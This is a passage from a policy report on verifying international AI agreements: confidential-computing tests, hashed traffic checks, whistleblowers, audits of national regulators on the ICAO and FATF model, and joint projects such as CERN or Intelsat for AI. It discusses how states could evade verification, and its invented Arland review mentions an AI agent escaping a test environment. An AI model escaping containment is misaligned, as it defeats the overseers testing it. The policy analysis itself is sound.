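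Companies can already let an outsider test a model without handing over its weights. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The parties first inspected the code that would carry out the test. A protected part of the computer then ran the code on private data from more than one organisation, and each party saw only the result. Recent Nvidia chips support this technique, called confidential computing.

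Testers also have reason to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use this approach widely today. He would not trust it with state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand the United States or China. For state secrets, he and his colleagues at the University of Oxford propose a neutral data centre that both countries would secure and watch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines this centre with special hardware in ordinary data centres that records what the chips did.

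*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes a similar system in more detail. The system relies on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data. Even a slight change to the data changes its hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

Suppose the United States and China agree that companies may offer the public only models that have passed a biological weapons test. American inspectors could then check a Chinese chatbot in six steps:

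1. The Chinese company gives the inspectors a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. A sealed computer confirms that the weights match the fingerprint, runs the test and reports only whether the model passed.
3. While the chatbot is in use, devices on the data centre's cables send the inspectors a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The company keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of these fingerprints at random.
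5. The company loads the matching data into the sealed computer, which gives the tested model the same requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
6. The inspectors learn only whether the answers match.

The first two steps show that a particular model passed. The rest provide evidence that customers are using that same model. No American sees the weights or a customer's message at any step.

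Each government would suspect that the other had tampered with the equipment. Cankaya therefore proposes that both countries supply their own computers for step 5, run the same check on each and compare the results before releasing anything. He would keep these machines inside the monitored data centre, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form.

The devices in step 3 raise the same suspicion. In the design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, a simple piece of glass splits the light in the fibre-optic cable that carries the fingerprints out, and sends the company an identical copy so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The devices would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre, though they wouldn't stop someone from running one. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

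A failed match would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the company cheated or that a cosmic ray changed one digit in a chip's memory. Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one error in a million would cause false alarms daily. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every false alarm as a violation, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheat could always blame a malfunction. Before the agreement starts, he wants the two sides to learn which errors are common and agree on how much more the operator must reveal after each unexplained failure.

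Privacy technology also can't improve a bad rule. A sealed computer can prove that a model passed a test, but no test can yet show that a model is safe, so inspectors might precisely confirm a result that doesn't matter much.

### Is the country hiding anything?

Devices in a declared data centre can't see a secret one somewhere else. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records, satellites and people.

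A large AI project employs many people, any of whom might report it if it were secret. Suppose 200 people know of a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. By the sampling formula, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. These figures are too high where a government can frighten everyone at once, because the formula only holds if each person decides independently. A project may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

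Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, and suggest limiting them to private reports about specific violations. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and look for contradictions in their accounts. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could also use them against dissidents.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites without the other country's permission, but their evidence is hard to use in public without exposing its source. Under a proposal from Uppsala University to get around this, an international network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection. No country would have to accuse another, as it must to demand a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual, and negotiators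 could argue about that for years.

Baker and colleagues combine the technical methods and the human ones into six layers:

| Layer | What it does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own work for confidential analysis | Gives the most detail | Rivals may not trust the chip's maker; countries may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
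| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs a separate trusted data centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
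| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Needs no permission | Other countries can't easily check it |

Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. That redundancy is the plan's main attraction. If each layer missed a violation half the time, and for unrelated reasons, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, an undeclared site would have neither network taps nor sensors.

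The report is a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not gone through formal peer review when RAND issued it. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three years of the progress assumed above would bring a 10²⁶ run close to the bottom of that range.

### How much of this is ready?

Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and sorts them by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one group because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

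| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | On-site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Plausible, but with no working prototype | Chips that count their own operations, proof of training, secure off-switches |
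| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training that starts only after several governments approve it |

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least developed, with physical inspection the main exception. For example, he cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop features such as a secure counter inside each chip, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Even on the shortest timeline, that would take five and a half years. If training efficiency kept tripling every year until then, about 70 of today's chips could do the work of 29,000. He also expects more countries to learn to make advanced chips, which would make new features harder to impose. If countries waited for perfect chips before agreeing a treaty, it might therefore come too late.

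Other researchers sound more optimistic, largely because they rely less on new chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the 2024 report's methods require years of research. They argue that access can often make up for missing technology, because an inspector who is allowed to enter the building and count the chips doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. The argument is technically convincing, but governments want the technology so that they can avoid giving inspectors that access.

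The experts who advised the UN board disagreed even more widely about building checks into hardware. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to start production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible, at least between governments.

A few groups began practical trials in 2026. Amodo, the engineering company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that these systems might check, for example that a company is using its chips only to run models, or that it is training with agreed code and data.

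Lucid Computing, a start-up, is preparing a tougher test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will install equipment to show where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system without showing Lucid its plan beforehand, and will publish the results even if the system fails. This is the right kind of test, because a method that works only when operators are honest is of little use in a treaty.

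Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. At the 100,000-chip data centre, a 10% error over 100 days would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough to conceal a run above the EU's threshold. Nobody has yet worked out how to expand such a system from 16 chips to 100,000. A progress review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, found that the algorithms for re-running work had advanced well, but that work on securing the computers, installing the taps reliably and guarding the buildings was "not on track". Both companies build this equipment, which gives them a commercial reason to call for more research but also makes their account of its shortcomings more believable.

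Baker and colleagues list the main research tasks. Engineers still need secure network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and small data centres that two rivals can trust. They also need software that can use the data passing between chips to check whether the chips did only the declared work, and better estimates of how much power a given job should use. Governments would then have to pay for pilots and invite skilled attackers to break them.

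Few people work on any of this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended what participants regarded as the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. A broader meeting in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. Participants in the first workshop concluded that China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. That could be a serious problem even if the technology works, because Beijing is unlikely to trust equipment that its own experts haven't helped to design and attack.

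### Small projects and military sites

Future agreements may need to cover more than large training runs. Ansari notes that developers can improve an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used to train it, or get better answers by letting it work longer on each question. An inspector who counted only the original training would miss both. Rules on how companies test and use models could cover some of this, and Cankaya designed his system partly for such rules. The system would have to examine individual computing jobs, which is more intrusive than counting chips, and it still couldn't monitor models small enough to run on somebody's own computer.

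Harack, Trager and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for military AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An army would be reluctant to let a rival examine the computer in a drone. The same taps and sensors would work in a military data centre if the armed forces let foreigners install them.

If a treaty exempted military data centres altogether, each country could move a forbidden project into one. The treaty could instead allow each country a fixed number of unmonitored chips and require verification that the rest were at declared sites. This allowance would have to stay well below what a dangerous project needed. On the figures used here, 10,000 chips would be too few for a 10²⁶ run today but enough for an equivalent run within a year. The two governments would therefore have to reduce the allowance regularly, and each would have to trust that the other's military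 had not kept more chips than it admitted.

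## Could countries audit each other's regulators, as they do in aviation and finance?

Countries could let each government regulate its own AI companies and check whether it regulates them well. This would avoid much of the difficulty of sending inspectors into foreign data centres, where they might learn secrets because the equipment that could prevent this isn't ready. Countries already oversee aviation this way. When a Thai airliner lands in Tokyo, Japan relies mainly on Thailand's regulator to have licensed the pilots and checked the maintenance, and international auditors examine whether the regulator is competent. This is a form of peer review, in which officials from other countries examine one country's laws and practice against an agreed standard.

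### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out how a similar system could apply to AI. They call it jurisdictional certification, and it has six steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators that oversee them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator applies them to companies.
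3. An International AI Organization examines whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products if any country in the supply chain lacks a certificate.
5. They also refuse to sell AI chips, models and other sensitive technology to uncertified countries.
6. After a period of notice, a country has to adopt both trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

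The last condition deals with the problem that countries usually prefer to let others punish an offender. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour could lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the agreement only by acting together. But this makes the scheme depend on a few large markets. If the United States or the European Union left, the remaining members would have to restrict their AI trade with it, and many would probably drop the condition instead.

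As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence to develop or release a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and have to turn away unlicensed customers. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent.

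Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban because a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Governments could more easily stop a hospital or bank from buying direct access to an uncertified model.

Auditing regulators protects secrets better than inspecting companies directly, because only the home regulator looks inside a company's models. Some secrets could still leak, because staff at the international body would need to understand the latest training methods to write useful standards, and the standards might reveal part of what they knew.

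A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. Outsiders might also find this monitoring more convincing than the country's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift, which would be less credible if the sign inside said the building's owner had done them.

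### What happens when an aviation regulator fails?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began auditing national regulators in 1999, after a rise in accidents. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains the method. Auditors cover eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. In each area they ask standard questions about eight elements of oversight, from having an aviation law to fixing known problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that the auditors mark satisfactory.

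By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 countries, with an average score of about 68% (ICAO, 2025). Countries did worst at resolving safety problems (57%), monitoring airlines and others after licensing them (63%) and employing qualified staff (63%). Regulators are evidently better at writing rules than at enforcing them, so an AI review that looked only at laws would miss weak enforcement.

The auditors visited both the United States and China in 2024, and the two countries also lend experts to the programme. This is encouraging for AI, because both let an international team examine their aviation regulators even though neither is subject to compulsory nuclear inspections.

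ICAO publishes the scores, and people notice them. When Nigeria got 70%, slightly above the world average, the trade press treated 75% as the pass mark and reported a failure (Aviation Metric, *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%*). Nigeria had 60 to 90 days to close the gaps. For the most serious failings, ICAO announces a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this means the government isn't supervising safety well enough, not necessarily that an airline is unsafe. At the end of 2024, six countries, including Russia, had nine such concerns outstanding between them.

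ICAO can't ground a country's airlines, but other countries can. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can bar airlines from countries whose regulators don't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

In 2015, after an audit, ICAO announced a concern about how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until 2025. Thailand had a strong reason to act because its airlines needed to land in other countries, and each of those countries could respond to the audit without waiting for an international vote.

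How much the audits have improved safety is less clear. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though traffic has grown, but ICAO credits several efforts, including the audits. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. But in the 2022–24 audits, 25 scores rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. These results may not be typical, because ICAO gives priority to countries where it sees more risk, but they suggest that a regulator can get worse after the auditors leave.

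### What does the financial grey list achieve?

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from several countries evaluate another country's laws and judge whether it achieves 11 results, such as investigating launderers and seizing their money. The FATF's members then meet to adopt the experts' report. A new round of evaluations began in 2025 and will take nearly six years. Belgium and Malaysia went first, under rules that give more weight to results, according to FATF (2025).

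A country with serious gaps that commits to an action plan with deadlines goes on the "grey list" while it carries out the plan. One that refuses to cooperate risks the blacklist, which in June 2026 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. That month the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia after visiting them, according to FATF (2026). This left 22 jurisdictions on the grey list, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

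The grey list doesn't forbid any transaction. It works because foreign banks don't want the cost and risk of dealing with a listed country. Economists disagree about how much money stays away:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average.
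- Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. When a country left the list, it recovered only 40% to 70% of what it had lost.

Both studies compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, so a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year would lose $1.9 billion in a quarter on the higher estimate and $325 million to $650 million on the lower one. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the effect of the listing, leaving out money that investors had already moved during the evaluation. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, but one by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which used records of cross-border payments, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer.

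None of this shows that listed countries catch more criminals, and Lagarda and Verastegui don't claim it does. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A parliament can pass a law within months to get off the list, but training police and prosecutors to use it takes years.

The FATF has less power over a country whose money other countries need. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for letting the owners of companies stay anonymous, but it never put the country on its grey list. In 2021 Congress required companies to report their owners, partly to meet international standards, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies. Peer review had helped change American law, but the United States could undo the change without risking that foreign banks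 would abandon it.

### Can pledges work without a penalty?

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 relies on peer pressure alone. Each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, updates it every five years and reports its progress. Outside experts review the reports, and all the countries periodically review their combined progress. A committee can help a country that falls behind, but can't punish it.

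Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and few would have done so if others could have fined them for missing a target. But only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline, and the United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's projection of warming this century under current policies fell from between 3 and 3.5°C in 2015 to 2.8°C in 2025, though some of that fall is due to cheaper solar and wind power.

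Pledges seem to help most where a government already has domestic reasons to act, because campaigners and ministers can cite the published target when arguing for action. For AI, pledges could give countries in a trust dilemma some reassurance about each other's intentions, but they would not deter a country that expected to win a race by cheating.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants to take the Paris model further. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations), she argues for voluntary commitments that countries regularly update, combined with mandatory incident reports, independent tests of dangerous systems and political bodies that could impose consequences. These additions would fix the Paris model's main weakness but make the agreement much harder to join.

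### An AI review of an invented country

Suppose a group of countries had agreed on standards for AI regulators and was about to review Arland, an invented country with one frontier AI company and a regulator with 40 staff. The reviewers might use ICAO's audit questions and the FATF's follow-up process.

In January the review body sends 100 questions. Arland's regulator answers them by April and attaches its laws, licences and inspection records. (Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, companies rather than governments answer the questions.) In May six assessors from other countries spend two weeks in the capital. They interview the regulator's testers without managers present and choose which files to read.

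The auditors find that the regulator licensed the company's newest model after reading the company's own test results, without repeating any of the tests. The year before, an agent had escaped from a test environment. The regulator ordered the company to repair the fault but never checked that it had done so.

| What the questions cover | Questions | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and rules | 25 | 24 |
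| The regulator's powers and budget | 20 | 16 |
| Qualified staff and testing methods | 20 | 11 |
| Licensing of models and data centres | 15 | 10 |
| Inspections after licensing | 10 | 4 |
| Fixing problems and imposing penalties | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

Arland's total of 68% would be about average in aviation. But it scored 24 out of 25 for its laws and only 7 out of 20 for inspecting companies and making them fix problems. Because the total hides this weakness, the assessors publish all six results and report the unchecked repair separately as an urgent concern.

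Arland gets a month to correct factual mistakes. The member countries then discuss the report, adopt it and publish it with Arland's reply. Arland agrees to check the repair within 60 days. It also agrees to hire 15 testers and repeat the company's most important tests within a year. Its parliament refused to pay for extra testers last year, but the minister can now show the finance committee a published report.

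Two assessors return the following summer. They read files opened since the first visit, interview the new testers and mark the weak areas again. The marks for staff and methods rise from 11 to 16, and those for inspections and penalties together rise from 7 to 13, bringing the total to 79. If Arland had ignored the plan, the other members would have issued a public warning, and their hospitals and banks might have stopped buying the company's products. Under the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, Arland would have lost its certificate.

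The assessors never examine the model or its weights, so the company has less reason to fear them than it would an inspector with access to its computers. But they can't say whether the model is safe, only whether Arland's regulator seriously tried to find out. They would also miss a project that the regulator didn't know about or had helped to hide.

### What did the AI companies offer the G7?

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. It could revise its standards every quarter, according to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a standing international body with "globally accepted standards for testing", according to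 Quartz (2026). The priorities of Anthropic's Dario Amodei included coordinated limits on chip exports to China.

The companies wanted common rules partly because following different ones in every country is expensive. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said afterwards that there was a consensus on finding a way to align standards between democracies (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). But the lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The summit's leaders did agree to share data and impartial evaluations, and to use common standards for assessing models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that this framework excludes China.

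OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that common standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The risk of losing access gives countries a real incentive to adopt such standards. Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without warning.

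But the incentive puts pressure on the wrong countries. In aviation, a country can turn away airlines from places with poor regulation. If access to American models is the reward, the United States can turn away countries with poor regulation, but those countries have little influence over the United States, where most of the dangerous development happens. They would need to examine the American regulator too, and be willing to give up American models if it failed.

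Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and governments should enforce them, because a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. The commentary mostly called for standards for fair market conduct, such as giving other developers access to computing power. Standards for preventing accidents would need different content but could use the same procedure.

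Brookings offers two models for enforcement, the FATF and the Basel Committee, which sets rules on how much capital banks must hold. Central banks founded the committee in 1974. Brookings mistakenly says that the G7 created it after the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the committee's third set of rules. Brookings also makes the Basel rules sound firmer than they are. National regulators enforce them, but each country writes its own version. In 2014 the committee's reviewers found the European Union's version "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, and nobody punished the EU.

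The G7 has made little progress since the summer. In September and October, France tried to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six countries and asked to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). An American official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France intends to try again in December.

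OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been considering a standards body of their own, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). They reportedly plan to model it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because federal law requires most of them to belong and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave. Other governments would also be relying on American companies to judge each other.

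### Box-ticking, politics and a shortage of assessors

Critics of peer review say it rewards governments for filling in forms. The aviation scores and the FATF's experience partly support them, since laws improve more easily than enforcement. Reviewers can reduce the problem by choosing which files to inspect and interviewing junior staff, as they do in Arland. But no test can yet show that a model is safe, so a regulator could follow every agreed procedure and still license a dangerous one.

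A country must also have a regulator to review. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said the Paris declaration would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The United States doesn't license frontier models at the federal level, so foreign reviewers would find voluntary tests, a voluntary accord and a few state laws. Honest reviewers would have to report that the country with the most frontier AI had failed most of the questions, and Washington would probably refuse the review to keep that from being published.

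Scores may also reflect politics. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on either list since the invasion, although Ukraine has asked it to. If American and Chinese officials marked each other's regulators, each side would suspect the other of marking it down for political reasons. ICAO handles this problem comparatively well. Its auditors answer fixed technical questions, and national governments decide separately what to do about the results. This separation helped the auditors record a concern about a country as powerful as Russia. An AI body could separate the two roles in the same way, and draw most of its assessors from countries outside the US-China rivalry.

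Those assessors would be hard to find. At the end of 2024 ICAO had 114 qualified auditors and experts worldwide, many of them on loan from governments. It completed 36 full audits in three years, and at that pace it would need more than 15 years to audit all 187 countries. Governments also asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's separate audits of airport and airline security. If AI reviews ran on that schedule, a model licensed just before one review would be long out of date by the next.

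But only a few countries have frontier developers, so an AI programme could start small and move faster. Sending six assessors to each of ten countries for two weeks a year would take 120 weeks of work, or about three full-time jobs, plus preparation and travel. The assessors would need to understand both frontier models and regulation. Few people do, but the national AI safety institutes already employ some of them.

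Military AI is harder to oversee. Trager and colleagues leave out government AI built for military or intelligence use because they expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and they think civilian rules would be a useful testing ground for military ones. ICAO's rules also leave out military aircraft, but this does little harm to passengers because an air force can't easily turn an airliner that failed its safety checks into a fighter. A government could much more easily move an unlicensed AI project into a defence laboratory.

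Certification is therefore better suited to dealing with careless companies than with an arms race, though it could provide some warning of one. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body might also track where AI chips are and who owns them. If thousands of chips disappeared from a certified country's civilian register, other governments would at least know to ask where they had gone.

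## Could countries share computing power, research and benefits?

A country that joined a certification scheme would mostly take on duties. Other proposals offer something in return. Countries could share in four ways:

- In joint safety research, scientists from several countries study how to test and control AI, and exchange what they find.
- In a shared computing facility, researchers from many countries run their own work on chips that governments have paid for together.
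- In a joint project, governments own the organisation that builds advanced AI.
- In benefit sharing, other countries get cheap use of a model, or part of the income from it, without helping to build it.

A leading country may give up very little by joining shared research, but a joint project could mean handing over its most valuable industry. People often use the phrase "CERN for AI" without making clear which they mean. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three versions: one would provide computing power for any large research project, one would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and one would study only how to understand and control AI.

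### How CERN and Intelsat divided costs and votes

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It now has about 25 member states. Each pays roughly in proportion to its national income but has one vote on the council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the contributions, has the same vote as Bulgaria. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members can accept these terms partly because discoveries in particle physics are hard to sell.

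In October 2026, CERN agreed with the French company Mistral to build Flare, an AI model trained on simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners want the physics community to share the benefits, which is easier to promise for a model that identifies particles than for one that writes code.

The satellite consortium Intelsat let countries share a valuable technology. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the inventions and technical data.

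Votes depended on expected use, which members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could go ahead with a launch after 60 days even if the Europeans objected. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

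The United States later gave up some of this control. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and began to transfer management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The Americans had expected to lose influence, but they cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. They got satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth and could serve poor countries with simple ground stations, whereas the telephone company AT&T had been planning a system mainly for rich countries.

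### Three plans for a joint AI project

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does (Reddel and Pataki, 2024, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*). *Building CERN for AI*, from Reddel's Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, describes a more ambitious institution that would do research on reliable AI and eventually build some of the world's most advanced models. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, an average of about €11 billion a year, which is roughly eight times CERN's annual budget. Politicians from the member countries would sit on its board, and companies could advise but not vote.

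In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block anyone else's training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The institution's scientists would work at a guarded site with no internet connection, perhaps in Singapore, and could not do similar work after they left. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

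Moving the work to an international laboratory would remove most of the pressure to rush, since no competitor could lawfully catch up, but it wouldn't make the work safe if nobody knows how to build such a system safely. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside how governments might be persuaded to agree to this.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's terms. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than those companies could otherwise afford. Forethought offers the details for criticism and expects many of them to be wrong.

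| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At first, EU countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Open to all countries, perhaps led by the United States and China | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy shares |
| Votes | Full members vote; partial members do not | No formula | By shareholding, with 52% for the United States |
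| Funding | The EU, member countries and companies | No formula | Founders invest in proportion to their shares |
| Who may use the result | Anyone, at first; for more dangerous models, licensed firms or only customers of a hosted service | Member countries, once a discovery has passed safety checks | Members; cheap but restricted use for countries that stop frontier training |
| Other frontier developers | Carry on as before | Illegal | Illegal in member countries |

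Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to settle most questions alone. The other founders would hold 15%, countries that had stopped frontier training would receive 10%, and 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy the shares for sale but could not vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody else received those votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds vote requirement by itself, and the other founders could block a major decision only by withholding their agreement.

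The founders would also have to negotiate permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 the Europeans could wait for better terms because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might instead make the United States stronger, and the country would then have less reason to give anything up.

### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed uranium mines and any plant able to make material for a bomb, and would have licensed safer work. The American officials who first proposed this thought inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. But if only the authority could run plants able to make bomb material, anyone else's would be a violation, whatever its purpose. MAGIC would have the same advantage, because inspectors would not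 need to judge the purpose of a large training run outside the laboratory.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to disarm before or after setting up controls. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union expected America's allies to outvote it, didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory and was already working on a bomb.

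The United States made the offer harder to trust by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. In August, Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

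*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which proposes a joint laboratory with an endowment of at least $15 billion, nevertheless lists the plan among its models. A joint project that included the United States and China would face the same dispute about timing. China would not want to stop training models while American companies still had better ones, and the United States would not want to hand those over before it knew that China had stopped. Forethought would avoid this problem by leaving China out of the founding group and inviting it to join later. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement would not bind America's main rival until it joined.

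### Chips for countries that have few

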